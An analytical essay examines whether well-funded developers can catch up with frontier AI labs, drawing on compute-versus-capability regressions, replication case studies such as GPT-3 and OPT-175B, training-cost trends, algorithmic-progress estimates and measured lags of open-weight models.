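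Because the LifeArchitect figures were uncertain, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without them. DeepSeek V3 then became the best model in the last period, and compute still appeared to contribute most. But they put V3's training compute at 10^25.8 operations, the result of applying the rule of six operations per parameter per token to all of V3's 671 billion parameters. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion parameters for any one token. Epoch AI counts only those 37 billion and gets about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, 18 times less.

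This correction reverses the result of the check. Between Llama 2 and V3, the score rose from 30.2% to 73.2%, an increase of 1.8 in log-odds. (The study's appendix gives 2.5, which is the figure for GPT-4.5.) Compute accounts for 1.5 of the 1.8 increase under the study's estimate, but only about 0.5 under Epoch AI's, which leaves 1.3, about as much as a 50-fold increase in compute would add. These numbers are approximate, because correcting the data would also change the slope. The same error probably helps explain why DeepSeek, a firm known for efficiency, comes last in the table.

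The estimates are least precise for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the firms that matter most to the futility argument. Their standard errors are nearly as large as the estimated effects. The data are consistent with OpenAI needing anywhere from five times as much compute as a small developer to hundreds of times less for the same score. The ranges for the three firms overlap almost completely, so the regression cannot show whether any of them has a better method than the others.

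The study also leaves out reasoning, the most important new method of its period. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because the data did not cover the compute these models use to reason before answering. Including them lowered the estimated contribution of scale to frontier progress, although compute remained the largest factor. The data end in March 2025, before developers had spent heavily on reinforcement learning.

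### Methods the leaders have not described

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the training behind reasoning models let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. Epoch AI says this figure is rough, based on limited data, and dependent on the benchmark. Even so, one family of methods may have been worth more than all the shared progress over two years that Mertens and colleagues found. When OpenAI released o1, no competitor had an equivalent, and a rival that put its whole budget into pretraining would have fallen behind.

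Larger budgets had already failed to guarantee a better product. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes that OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that 3.6 updated, took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, at most about a third of GPT-4.5's compute on the chip-based estimate above. Both compute figures are rough. Coding was the skill that customers were paying for, and OpenAI apparently could not achieve it with a larger run.

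Anthropic has made the clearest claim of a secret advance, about the jump in capability at Mythos Preview. In the model's system card, a safety report from April 2026, Anthropic calculated from its benchmark index that its models had recently improved between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it placed the break in the trend. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* put the jump at more than eight months of ordinary progress in about two months.

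Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to specific advances by its human researchers. The people involved confirmed in interviews that AI models had given them little help. Anthropic said this was its most direct evidence but the part it could least support in public, because the details were "research-sensitive". It gave external reviewers more information.

The statement was part of Anthropic's assessment of whether AI was already doubling the speed of its research, which would have crossed a threshold in its safety policy. Crediting humans helped Anthropic conclude that AI was not, so it had a reason to stress human research, though no obvious reason to invent an advance. It also did not say how much of the gain came from the advance and how much from the model's greater size. The size of the gain is itself uncertain, since few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure the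 model well.

If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic had found out how to make a very large model useful, the secret is a way of using compute. It wouldn't help a small developer that can't afford a run of that size. A rich follower could afford the run, but without the secret might get a model like GPT-4.5, which was large and disappointing.

### How methods spread

Many of the methods in strong models are public from the start. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) traced the origins of 36 pretraining techniques used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3. DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 techniques he listed for V3, and he suspects that even this overstates DeepSeek's share, because firms tend to cite their own work. Researchers elsewhere had developed and published the others. For example, Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost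 of training frontier AI models* describes how V3 learned to predict several tokens at once, much like the method Meta researchers had published earlier that year.

Barnett also found that researchers could have developed about half of the techniques with no more compute than GPT-2's training took, or with only eight H100 chips. A firm that has to reinvent a method may therefore need little hardware. But Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers reported, which leaves out failed attempts, and the compute used to develop a typical new technique was growing about 2.5-fold a year. His catalogue covers only pretraining methods in open-weight models, so we can't infer from it what the closed laboratories know.

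Researchers also carry methods with them when they change jobs. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes the leading companies as a closely connected system that hires from the same small pool of people, and reports that firms struggle to keep researchers even with enormous pay. Lilian Weng's departure from Thinking Machines Lab, which she had co-founded, prompted the article. Axios doesn't trace any particular method from one firm to another, so the article shows that researchers have the opportunity to transfer methods, but not how often they do.

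Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that researchers leave OpenAI for smaller firms such as France's Mistral AI, but that the richest laboratories also recruit from everyone else. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. This helps a well-funded follower, which can pay for experienced staff as readily as for chips.

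Outsiders can also rebuild a method after seeing that it works. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, even though little information was public. Reasoning models spread at least as fast. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model, and DeepSeek released R1 the following January. On the 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek published both models' scores, o1 scored higher on six and R1 on five. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took a tenth of o1's training compute, though it calls the figure for o1 speculative.

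DeepSeek then published its method, so followers did not have to rediscover it. Epoch AI judged at the time that DeepSeek's methods were about six months behind those of the leading American laboratories in efficiency.

Cloutier and colleagues describe the same cycle in each era since 2022. One laboratory makes an advance and pulls ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap. They timed how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each era. The delay was about 8.5 months for reasoning models, counted from the o1 preview, and 4.8 months for agents, counted from Claude Opus 4.5. They conclude that the delay halves with each era, but they have data for only three eras, and they chose the models and most of the benchmarks themselves.

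These times also don't directly measure how fast methods spread. A follower can match a score by using a different method, using more compute, training on the leader's outputs, or training for the benchmark itself. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Moonshot, may have scored higher on Cloutier and colleagues' tests than Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's public successor to Mythos Preview, yet they still preferred Fable for their daily work. If K3 is as capable as Fable, Anthropic's undisclosed advance protected its lead for only a few months. Otherwise, the advance may still give Anthropic an edge that benchmarks don't measure.

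Copying a rival's method takes time and compute. A firm that learned the method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the rival moved on. Most firms also have to find out which details matter. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, as OpenAI does. If learning from others saved most of this work, followers should use a larger share of their compute for final runs than leaders do. In Epoch AI's comparison, MiniMax used a larger share than OpenAI, but Z.ai did not.

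### What this means for a rich follower

How much secrets matter depends on the follower's budget. Epoch AI analyzed firms with about a tenth of the leaders' compute and concluded that better or borrowed methods probably can't close a gap that large. The leaders can copy methods too, and they can run more experiments, so most advances that help the poorer firms also help the richer ones. For these followers, compute is the main obstacle, much as Mertens and colleagues say.

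But the futility argument is about actors who can pay for as much compute as the leader. When two developers use the same amount of compute, the compute term in the regression cancels out, and any difference in performance comes from the developer effect and chance variation between training runs. The developer effect is the study's weakest measurement for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The finding that compute explains most frontier performance is therefore weak evidence that a rich newcomer would match them.

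The undisclosed part may have grown since the study's data ended, because developers now do more of the work in post-training, which they describe less fully than pretraining. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which studies how models built on small budgets catch up with the frontier, warns that this catch-up could slow substantially if leaders keep their methods and data to themselves. It adds that some innovations suit only one firm's combination of models, hardware and the software around them. Even if a departing researcher explained such a method in full, the new employer might gain little from it.

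So far, a general idea, such as training a model to reason, seems to stay exclusive for less than a year. An advantage in data or accumulated engineering probably lasts longer, because a follower can learn little about how to reproduce either from seeing the finished model. A well-funded follower can therefore expect to learn the leader's main ideas without being told, but must pay for its own experiments as well as its final training run.

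## What does it cost to match a frontier model?

The price of matching a model depends heavily on when the follower starts. When Meta built its own version of GPT-3 two years after OpenAI, it paid perhaps an eighth as much for computing. Over the same period, the leading developers moved on to models that cost far more than GPT-3.

### Replicating GPT-3

Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities is the best record of what it takes to copy a large language model. He examined GPT-3 and eight other models, using public documents and conversations with about 17 people who had worked on such systems. Only two projects had openly set out to replicate GPT-3. EleutherAI's fell short, and Meta's produced OPT-175B, which has the same number of parameters as GPT-3. The table gives Cottier's estimates for GPT-3 and OPT-175B, with his 90% ranges in brackets.

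| | GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | OPT-175B (Meta, 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | $12 million (5–33) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3) |
| All compute, including experiments | $49 million (15–130) | $6 million (4–10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

The figures for total compute are less reliable than those for the final training run, because Cottier relied on intuition and one expert's opinion to assume that a project uses two to five times as much compute as its final run. The cost of the final run is also uncertain. Fortune (2024) cites an estimate from Lambda, a cloud provider, of just over $4.6 million for GPT-3.

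Most of the saving came from better chips. OpenAI had used Nvidia's V100, and Meta used the newer A100, which can do up to six times as much work for about the same rental price. Meta could also build on Megatron-LM, Nvidia's free software for splitting a model across many chips, and the model settings in OpenAI's paper. Cottier estimates that publishing such settings saves a developer trying to match the model about 8% of the compute.

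The run was still difficult. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes training on 992 chips, each doing up to 147 trillion operations per second. At that speed, GPT-3's training compute would take 25 days. But over two months, hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and take more than 100 machines out of service. At times the loss also shot up, and the engineers had to go back to an earlier copy of the model and continue with a lower learning rate.

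OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 tasks when the prompt contained no examples. Its accuracy across 14 benchmarks was on average about 2% worse than GPT-3's, which just met Cottier's standard for a successful replication. He calls that standard somewhat arbitrary and says he chose it partly because Meta had described the two models as comparable.

Compute was the main obstacle for the developers Cottier studied, followed by a shortage of people who had trained large models before. For an average project, he estimates that compute cost 16 times as much as salaries and 31 times as much as gathering the raw text. Publicity about GPT-3's abilities, donated compute and free software helped them most.

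Google and DeepMind were exceptions. They already had the chips, engineers and data, but had not realised how useful a model like GPT-3 would be. DeepMind surpassed GPT-3 in seven months and Google in about 18. EleutherAI wrote that the only secret was that GPT-3 was possible, which was close to true for developers with these resources.

Cottier was 85% confident that in the two years after GPT-3, every publicly known model like it came from a machine-learning company with more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership that included one. He found none that a university, a very small company or a volunteer group had built alone. EleutherAI was wrong that "just about anyone" could build such a model.

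### Paying for inexperience

Cottier also modelled how far money can make up for a lack of skill. In his model, the compute budget for a project is

budget = K × D × P/U

P is what the final training run would cost at the normal cloud rate if every chip worked at full speed. U is the fraction of full speed the chips actually reach, D is the fraction of the normal rate the team pays, and K is the whole project's compute divided by the final run's compute.

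For a copy of GPT-3 trained on A100 chips, P is about $0.82 million. A leading laboratory might run its chips at 50% of full speed, pay the equivalent of 30% of the cloud rate because it owns them, and use as much compute for experiments as for the final run. It would then spend 2 × 0.3 × 0.82/0.5, or about $1 million. A less experienced team might reach 30% of full speed, pay 63% of the cloud rate under a one-year contract, and need five times the final run's compute in total. It would spend 5 × 0.63 × 0.82/0.3, or about $8.6 million.

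Cottier concludes from this model that a team with about $10 million for compute would need only about four people with two years' experience between them. With $2 million, it would need talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. The model is crude, but it supports EleutherAI's premise that a team with enough money can buy whatever else it needs, at least when the model it wants to replicate has a public design. It also shows why a cost estimate based on a leading laboratory's efficiency can be several times too low for a newcomer.

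### EleutherAI stops at 20 billion parameters

The largest model EleutherAI completed in its attempt to replicate GPT-3 was GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained it on chips donated by the cloud company CoreWeave. Its announcement in February (EleutherAI, 2022) described a year of debugging and of shipping delays caused by the chip shortage. GPT-NeoX-20B averaged 49.3% on seven language tests, compared with 54.0% for the largest GPT-3 model and 50.4% for a smaller Meta model with 13 billion parameters.

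It is debatable whether the volunteers could have gone on to train a model of GPT-3's size. They had 96 A100 chips, about a tenth as many as Meta had, and each performed 117 trillion operations per second. At that speed, a run with GPT-3's compute would have taken about 325 days, even with no failures.

Stella Biderman, one of the project's leading members, told Cottier that the team largely knew what it was doing after training several smaller models, but that it was short of compute, tested less than it should have and "probably got a bit lucky." EleutherAI used two-thirds of the project's compute for the final run, an unusually large share. It lacked the compute to tune the model's settings at full scale, so it adapted them from OpenAI's paper and small experiments. According to the technical report, *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), these settings were almost certainly not the best ones. Relying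 on volunteers also constrained the project. Phang and colleagues report that some lost interest or delivered their work late.

DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling law weeks after EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B. Cottier calculated from its formula that a 15-billion-parameter model could match GPT-3 with 1.05 × 10²³ operations, slightly more than the 9.3 × 10²² he estimated for GPT-NeoX-20B. He concluded that a group like EleutherAI could now replicate GPT-3 if it collected enough text. However, he used the formula's original constants, and the corrected ones give 1.9 × 10²³ operations. EleutherAI would therefore have needed about twice the compute it used, and another donor might have supplied the rest.

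### The price of a frontier run

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), a study from Epoch AI and Stanford University, found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

Growth may have slowed a little since then. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026. They show costs rising roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars, or about a doubling every year. Both the level and the trend are uncertain because the leading developers rarely disclose what they spend.

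Company heads have given higher figures. Fortune reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman put GPT-4's training cost at "more than" $100 million. In 2023, Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected models costing over $1 billion in 2024 and perhaps one costing $10 billion by 2025. Epoch AI's estimates remained below $1 billion well after both dates.

Part of the disagreement may be about which costs to count. Epoch AI spreads the price of the chips over their working life and counts only the share for the weeks a training run used them. A follower that owns no chips must either rent them at a price that includes the owner's profit or buy a whole cluster, which costs much more upfront but remains useful after the run.

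Chips are also only part of the cost. For the models it studied in detail, Epoch AI attributes 47–67% of the development cost to hardware, 29–49% to research staff and 2–6% to energy. The servers that hold the chips and the network that connects them make up a sizeable share of the hardware cost. Staff account for much more of the total here than in Cottier's estimates for GPT-3-like models, though he counted only salaries, not benefits or hiring costs.

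### What the final run leaves out

Before a developer starts the run that produces a named model, it tests ideas at smaller scale, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI spent on this work. MiniMax and Z.ai had disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. For OpenAI, they relied on an earlier Epoch AI estimate. They calculated the cost of the two Chinese companies' final runs from the compute used to train each released model, an assumed chip speed and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

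| Company | Period | Research and training compute | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

MiniMax's larger share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training compute Denain and Wu had to guess. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to about 12%, though this is a lower bound because the total still includes research spending on those models. The final run's share of computing operations is probably higher than its share of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

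The best-known misleading price is the $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek calculated it in its technical report by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 each, and noted that it excludes earlier research and experiments. If DeepSeek's final run took the same share of research compute as those of the other three companies, the full compute bill was between $25 million and $58 million, before salaries and data. That is still cheap by American standards, but it is four to ten times the headline figure.

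The same reasoning gives a rough price for matching a frontier model in 2026. If the final run costs $400 million, research compute at these shares costs $1.8 billion to $4.2 billion. A follower could spend less on research because it can read about some of the ideas or infer them from the leader's success, but it may also need more attempts to get the final run right.

Keeping up with the leaders costs even more. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about as much as Epoch AI estimates the whole company spent in 2025. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These totals include the cost of serving customers, which a follower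 could avoid if it wanted the model only for its own use.

### Why an old capability gets cheaper

A developer that waits to match a frontier model pays much less, because chips and methods both improve. Chips improved between GPT-3 and OPT-175B, for example. Improvements in methods, called algorithmic progress, let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. Estimates of how much less range from about 3 times to 60 times per year.

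The lowest estimate of algorithmic progress comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They compared over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, or fallen by a factor of 2.8 a year, with a plausible range of roughly 1.8 to 5. A later estimate from benchmark scores is a factor of about 6 a year. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a factor of 16 to 60.

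The estimates differ partly because some studies measure loss and others measure benchmark scores. Loss reflects pretraining, so studies based on it miss most of the gains from post-training. Benchmark scores include those gains, but training a model for the test or on a stronger model's outputs also raises its scores, which makes progress look faster.

The estimated rate of progress also depends on whether researchers track the typical developer or the most efficient one. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, shared progress was a factor of 2.7 a year, but the least compute that any major developer needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of five to seven a year. A state that wants to predict when the first follower will catch up should use the faster rate, while a follower with ordinary skills should plan with the slower one.

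Small differences in how fast the cost falls have large effects on how long a follower must wait. If a capability costs $1 billion today and a follower has $10 million, the cost must fall 100-fold. If it falls by a factor of r each year, this takes (log 100)/(log r) years.

A well-funded follower can match a capability sooner because its budget grows too. Suppose it always spends a tenth of what the leader spends, both budgets grow 2.4-fold a year, and the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of r each year. After the leader reaches a capability, the follower's tenfold shortfall shrinks by a factor of 2.4r each year, so the follower can match that capability after log 10/log(2.4r) years.

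| Yearly fall in cost (r) | Wait until $1 billion becomes $10 million | Lag of a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 14 months |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 10 months |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 8 months |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 6 months |

The calculation ignores cheaper chips, which would shorten all the lags, and the time needed to learn the leader's methods and complete a training run, which would lengthen them. The lags in the second column vary much less than those in the first, so which estimate of algorithmic progress is right matters less for a rich follower than for a poor one.

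### Who gains from cheaper training

Falling costs help the leader as well as the follower. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish an access effect, in which more actors can afford to build a model of a given capability, from a performance effect, in which every actor gets a more capable model for the same money.

If efficiency triples in a year, a developer with $333 million can build a model that cost $1 billion the year before. A leader that spends $1 billion again can build one that would have cost $3 billion. Followers can therefore match older capabilities, but the leader still reaches new ones first, including any dangerous ones.

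This model supports EleutherAI's first conclusion, that well-funded actors will get the capability, but only for a capability that already exists. In this model, the delay also has some value because it gives people time to prepare before the capability spreads. Pilz, Heim and Brown note that the leader's advantage could shrink if performance reaches a ceiling. But even a small advantage could matter in direct competition, where being slightly better may be enough to win.

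*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that the returns to compute diminish so strongly that models built on small budgets will approach the performance of the best. The refitted Chinchilla formula shows how this could happen. If a follower trains with 10²³ operations and the leader with 10²⁵, their losses differ by about 0.12. If both then use a thousand times as much compute, so that the leader still has 100 times as much as the follower, the difference falls to 0.035. Another thousandfold increase for both reduces it to 0.010.

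The two models' losses converge even if the leader's compute grows faster than the follower's, as long as the follower's compute keeps growing. The leader's loss cannot go below the floor, so its lead can never exceed the follower's reducible loss, which shrinks as the follower's compute grows.

The argument is sound for loss on a fixed collection of text, which is what Gundlach and his co-authors model, but much less certain for capability. They give reasons to think that differences in loss track important skills. However, one model can complete a long task while another with slightly higher loss makes a mistake halfway. A leader with better reinforcement learning may also stay ahead even if all models' loss on ordinary text converges.

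The cost of training small models may also fall more slowly than the cost of training large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tried to account for the estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Removing important innovations from small models one at a time explained less than a tenfold gain, and other innovations in the literature explained a further gain of less than tenfold. Most of the rest came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network, with transformers. That change saved a larger share of compute as models grew, so its benefit was far greater at frontier scale than in a small model.

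Epoch AI also expects such innovations to favour developers with more compute. If these innovations account for much of the measured progress, a follower with $10 million cannot count on the yearly rates in the table and could wait longer than 4.2 years for the capability that $1 billion buys today. A follower that can pay for a training run as large as the leader's gets the full saving.

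## Who has caught up with the frontier, and how long did it take?

GPT-4 is a harder test of EleutherAI's prediction than GPT-3 was. A follower had to pay for a much larger training run and also work out how to do it, because OpenAI disclosed so little about the model when it came out in March 2023. Of the many companies that tried, several have since built models far better than the original GPT-4, and a few have matched the best model available at the time. Other rich companies fell behind, gave up or used a rival's model instead.

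### How many developers reached GPT-4's scale

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models, including GPT-4, that probably took at least 10²⁵. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had trained 19 of them. The other 14 came from nine developers: Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection in the United States, ByteDance, Z.ai and Huawei in China, Mistral in France, and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

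In little more than two years, eleven developers besides OpenAI had paid for a training run at least about half the size of GPT-4's. This is good evidence that money can buy scale, but weaker evidence that scale produces capability. Developers often disclosed too little for Epoch AI to calculate their compute, so for several models it estimated compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models of known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Because the evidence that these models had large training runs was their high scores, they can't also be used as evidence that large runs produce high scores.

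The list also leaves out DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the most successful followers, because they used less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, little more than a quarter of GPT-4's total. Yet it scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 126 for the first version of GPT-4. By then, better methods had greatly reduced the compute needed to reach GPT-4's level, and catching up meant matching newer models.

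### Five entrants

The table below compares five developers that kept trying to catch up. Few companies publish what they spend, so the table uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute instead of budgets. A model's lag is the time since a leading closed model first scored as high. The lags for xAI and Meta are calculated from the scores and release dates in Epoch AI's index. Those for Moonshot and Amazon come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses a different index.

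| Developer | Start | Training compute (operations) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Founded in 2023 | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | Level with OpenAI's o3 in July 2025, 12 weeks after o3's release |
| Meta | Trained OPT-175B in 2022 | 5.2 × 10²⁵ (Llama 4 Behemoth, unfinished) | Muse Spark two months behind in April 2026 |
| Moonshot | Founded in 2023 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ (Kimi K2.5) | Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind in November 2026 |
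| Amazon | Announced its Titan models in 2023 | No estimate | Ergo 175 days behind in December 2026 |
| Mistral | Founded in 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (Mistral Large 2) | Matched GPT-4's training compute in 2024, but has not led |

xAI is the clearest case of a newcomer buying its way to the frontier. Grok 4 took about 24 times GPT-4's compute, and it scored 147.4 on Epoch AI's index, against 147.3 for o3. The company was little more than two years old. But OpenAI's GPT-5 passed Grok 4 within a month, and Epoch AI estimates that it took only about an eighth as much compute. Half a year later, Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4 with roughly one eighty-sixth of the compute.

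Epoch AI calls its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but even if they are off by a factor of several, xAI's model would still be the most expensive of these. In its essay on followers with less compute, Epoch AI also suggests that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size. xAI caught up with the leaders through spending, and OpenAI then moved ahead again by using better methods.

Meta fell behind despite having chips, money and years of experience. Its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had come close to the frontier in 2024, but according to Cloutier and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick ended the optimism about open-weight models that DeepSeek's R1 had created early in 2025. Meta was also training a larger version, Behemoth, but Epoch AI mentions reports that people at the company discussed abandoning it for a closed model.

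Meta then hired many researchers from its rivals, and in April 2026 it released Muse Spark, available only through Meta's own services. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had passed that score on 5 February, 62 days earlier. Meta recovered in about a year. Such a quick recovery by a rich company fits EleutherAI's prediction, though outsiders can't tell how much of it came from the new researchers and how much from more compute.

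Moonshot had much less money than Meta or xAI. Its models rose on Epoch AI's index from 145.6 in November 2025 to 151.6 the following April. In July 2026, it announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) counted Moonshot's own published results on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

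A company chooses which benchmarks to publish, so outside tests are better evidence. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) put Kimi K3 within three points of Fable 5 on its Intelligence Index, at about a third of the cost per task. This makes Moonshot the best single case for EleutherAI's prediction. However, Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs. If Moonshot did, some of its success depended on access to the model it was trying to match.

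Amazon's case shows that wealth doesn't determine which followers catch up first. Its 1.1-trillion-parameter model, Ergo, was the strongest American open-weight model when Amazon published the weights on 1 December 2026, but Raschka places it about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon may have had less reason to hurry, since it has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud service.

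Mistral matched GPT-4's training compute with Mistral Large 2, about 16 months after GPT-4's release, but it did not stay near the front. The three leading open-weight models that Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) listed in April came from Moonshot, the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi and DeepSeek. To stay there, a developer that reaches the frontier's scale has to pay for a larger training run soon afterwards, and probably for another the year after that.

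### Rich companies that stopped or never started

Inflection trained two models with about 10²⁵ operations each. It said the second, Inflection-2.5, had used 40% of GPT-4's compute. In March 2024, the month Inflection released that model, Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff, and Inflection stopped competing to build the best model. It had raised more than a billion dollars and built a model near GPT-4's level, but its business was too small to pay for the next one.

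Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, three of the richest companies in the world, had no model that clearly reached GPT-4's scale more than two years after GPT-4's release. None of the three is on Epoch AI's list, although Microsoft was one of the seven companies whose releases Epoch AI reviewed most thoroughly. Some of their models could be among the 22 that Epoch AI could not confidently place above or below the threshold.

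Microsoft had little need for its own frontier model, because its partnership with OpenAI gave it the right to use OpenAI's models. Apple had trained smaller models of its own. In January 2026, it announced with Google that it would base the next generation on Google's Gemini.

This doesn't prove that Microsoft or Apple couldn't have built a frontier model, since a company that can license a good model may decide that building its own would be a poor investment. But it does limit what EleutherAI's claim can mean, because an actor needs a reason to keep paying for training runs year after year, as well as the money. A company that can license the leader's model has less reason to do so than a state whose rival won't share its model.

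There are probably more failures than these. Epoch AI counts only publicly disclosed models, so its list leaves out any run that a company abandoned in private. Among lesser-known developers, it searched mainly for models with high scores, so it could easily have missed an expensive model that performed badly. Nobody can therefore calculate from the list what share of well-funded attempts succeed.

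Governments have hardly tested the prediction. The closest case is Aramco, which the Saudi government controls. Its Metabrain model took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and has never led Epoch AI's index. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, so five of the twelve developers on the list (Aramco, Mistral, ByteDance, Z.ai and Huawei) have not reached it in that time.

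### How to compute a lag

Case histories show who caught up, but a lag allows comparison across many releases. The blogger yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses a simple formula:

lag = D − T

A model's lag is the time between the first day any closed model scored at least as high and the model's own release. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, for example, came out in June 2026 and scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, so that was GLM-5.2's lag. By June, Fable 5 had scored 60, so GLM-5.2 was also nine points behind in capability.

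Raschka applied the same method to open-weight models released between May 2024 and December 2026. He used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which places models from different years on a common scale. He chose it over the firm's Intelligence Index because the tests in that index change from one version to the next.

| Open-weight model | Weights public | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days |
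| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 days |

These five lags range from about two to six months and show no clear trend. The two most recent are the shortest and the longest, so the answer for late 2026 depends heavily on the company.

Measuring the lag at release also makes followers look closer to the frontier, because the lag grows every day until a better follower appears. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the model it matched. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) then reported that Moonshot had taken 93 days to reach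 that level, when it had taken 64.

If a model is L days behind at release and no better follower appears for the next W days, the lag grows from L to L + W, and its average over that time is

average lag = L + W/2

A follower that is 60 days behind at each release and releases a model every 120 days is 120 days behind on average, though it could truthfully report a 60-day lag in its press releases.

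The choice of D also matters. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists the model as proprietary and released in October, so customers could use it before the weights were public. Counted from October, it was only one to two months behind Fable 5.1. The October date is the right one for judging how fast Moonshot can match a rival, but the November date matters more for knowing when anybody could run such a model without supervision.

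### Three months, four or six?

Epoch AI estimates the average lag rather than the lag at release. In October 2025, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by about three months on average since January 2023. In May 2026, it repeated the calculation for the first five months of that year and found an average lag of four months.

For each day, Epoch AI takes the open-weight model with the highest score so far and looks for the latest date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. Scores are uncertain because each rests on a limited set of benchmarks, so Epoch AI recalculates all the scores many times, each time from a random selection of the benchmark results. The open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older frontier model in at least 5% of these recalculations.

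This rule favors the follower, because a model that scores below its rival in 94% of the recalculations still counts as level with it. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

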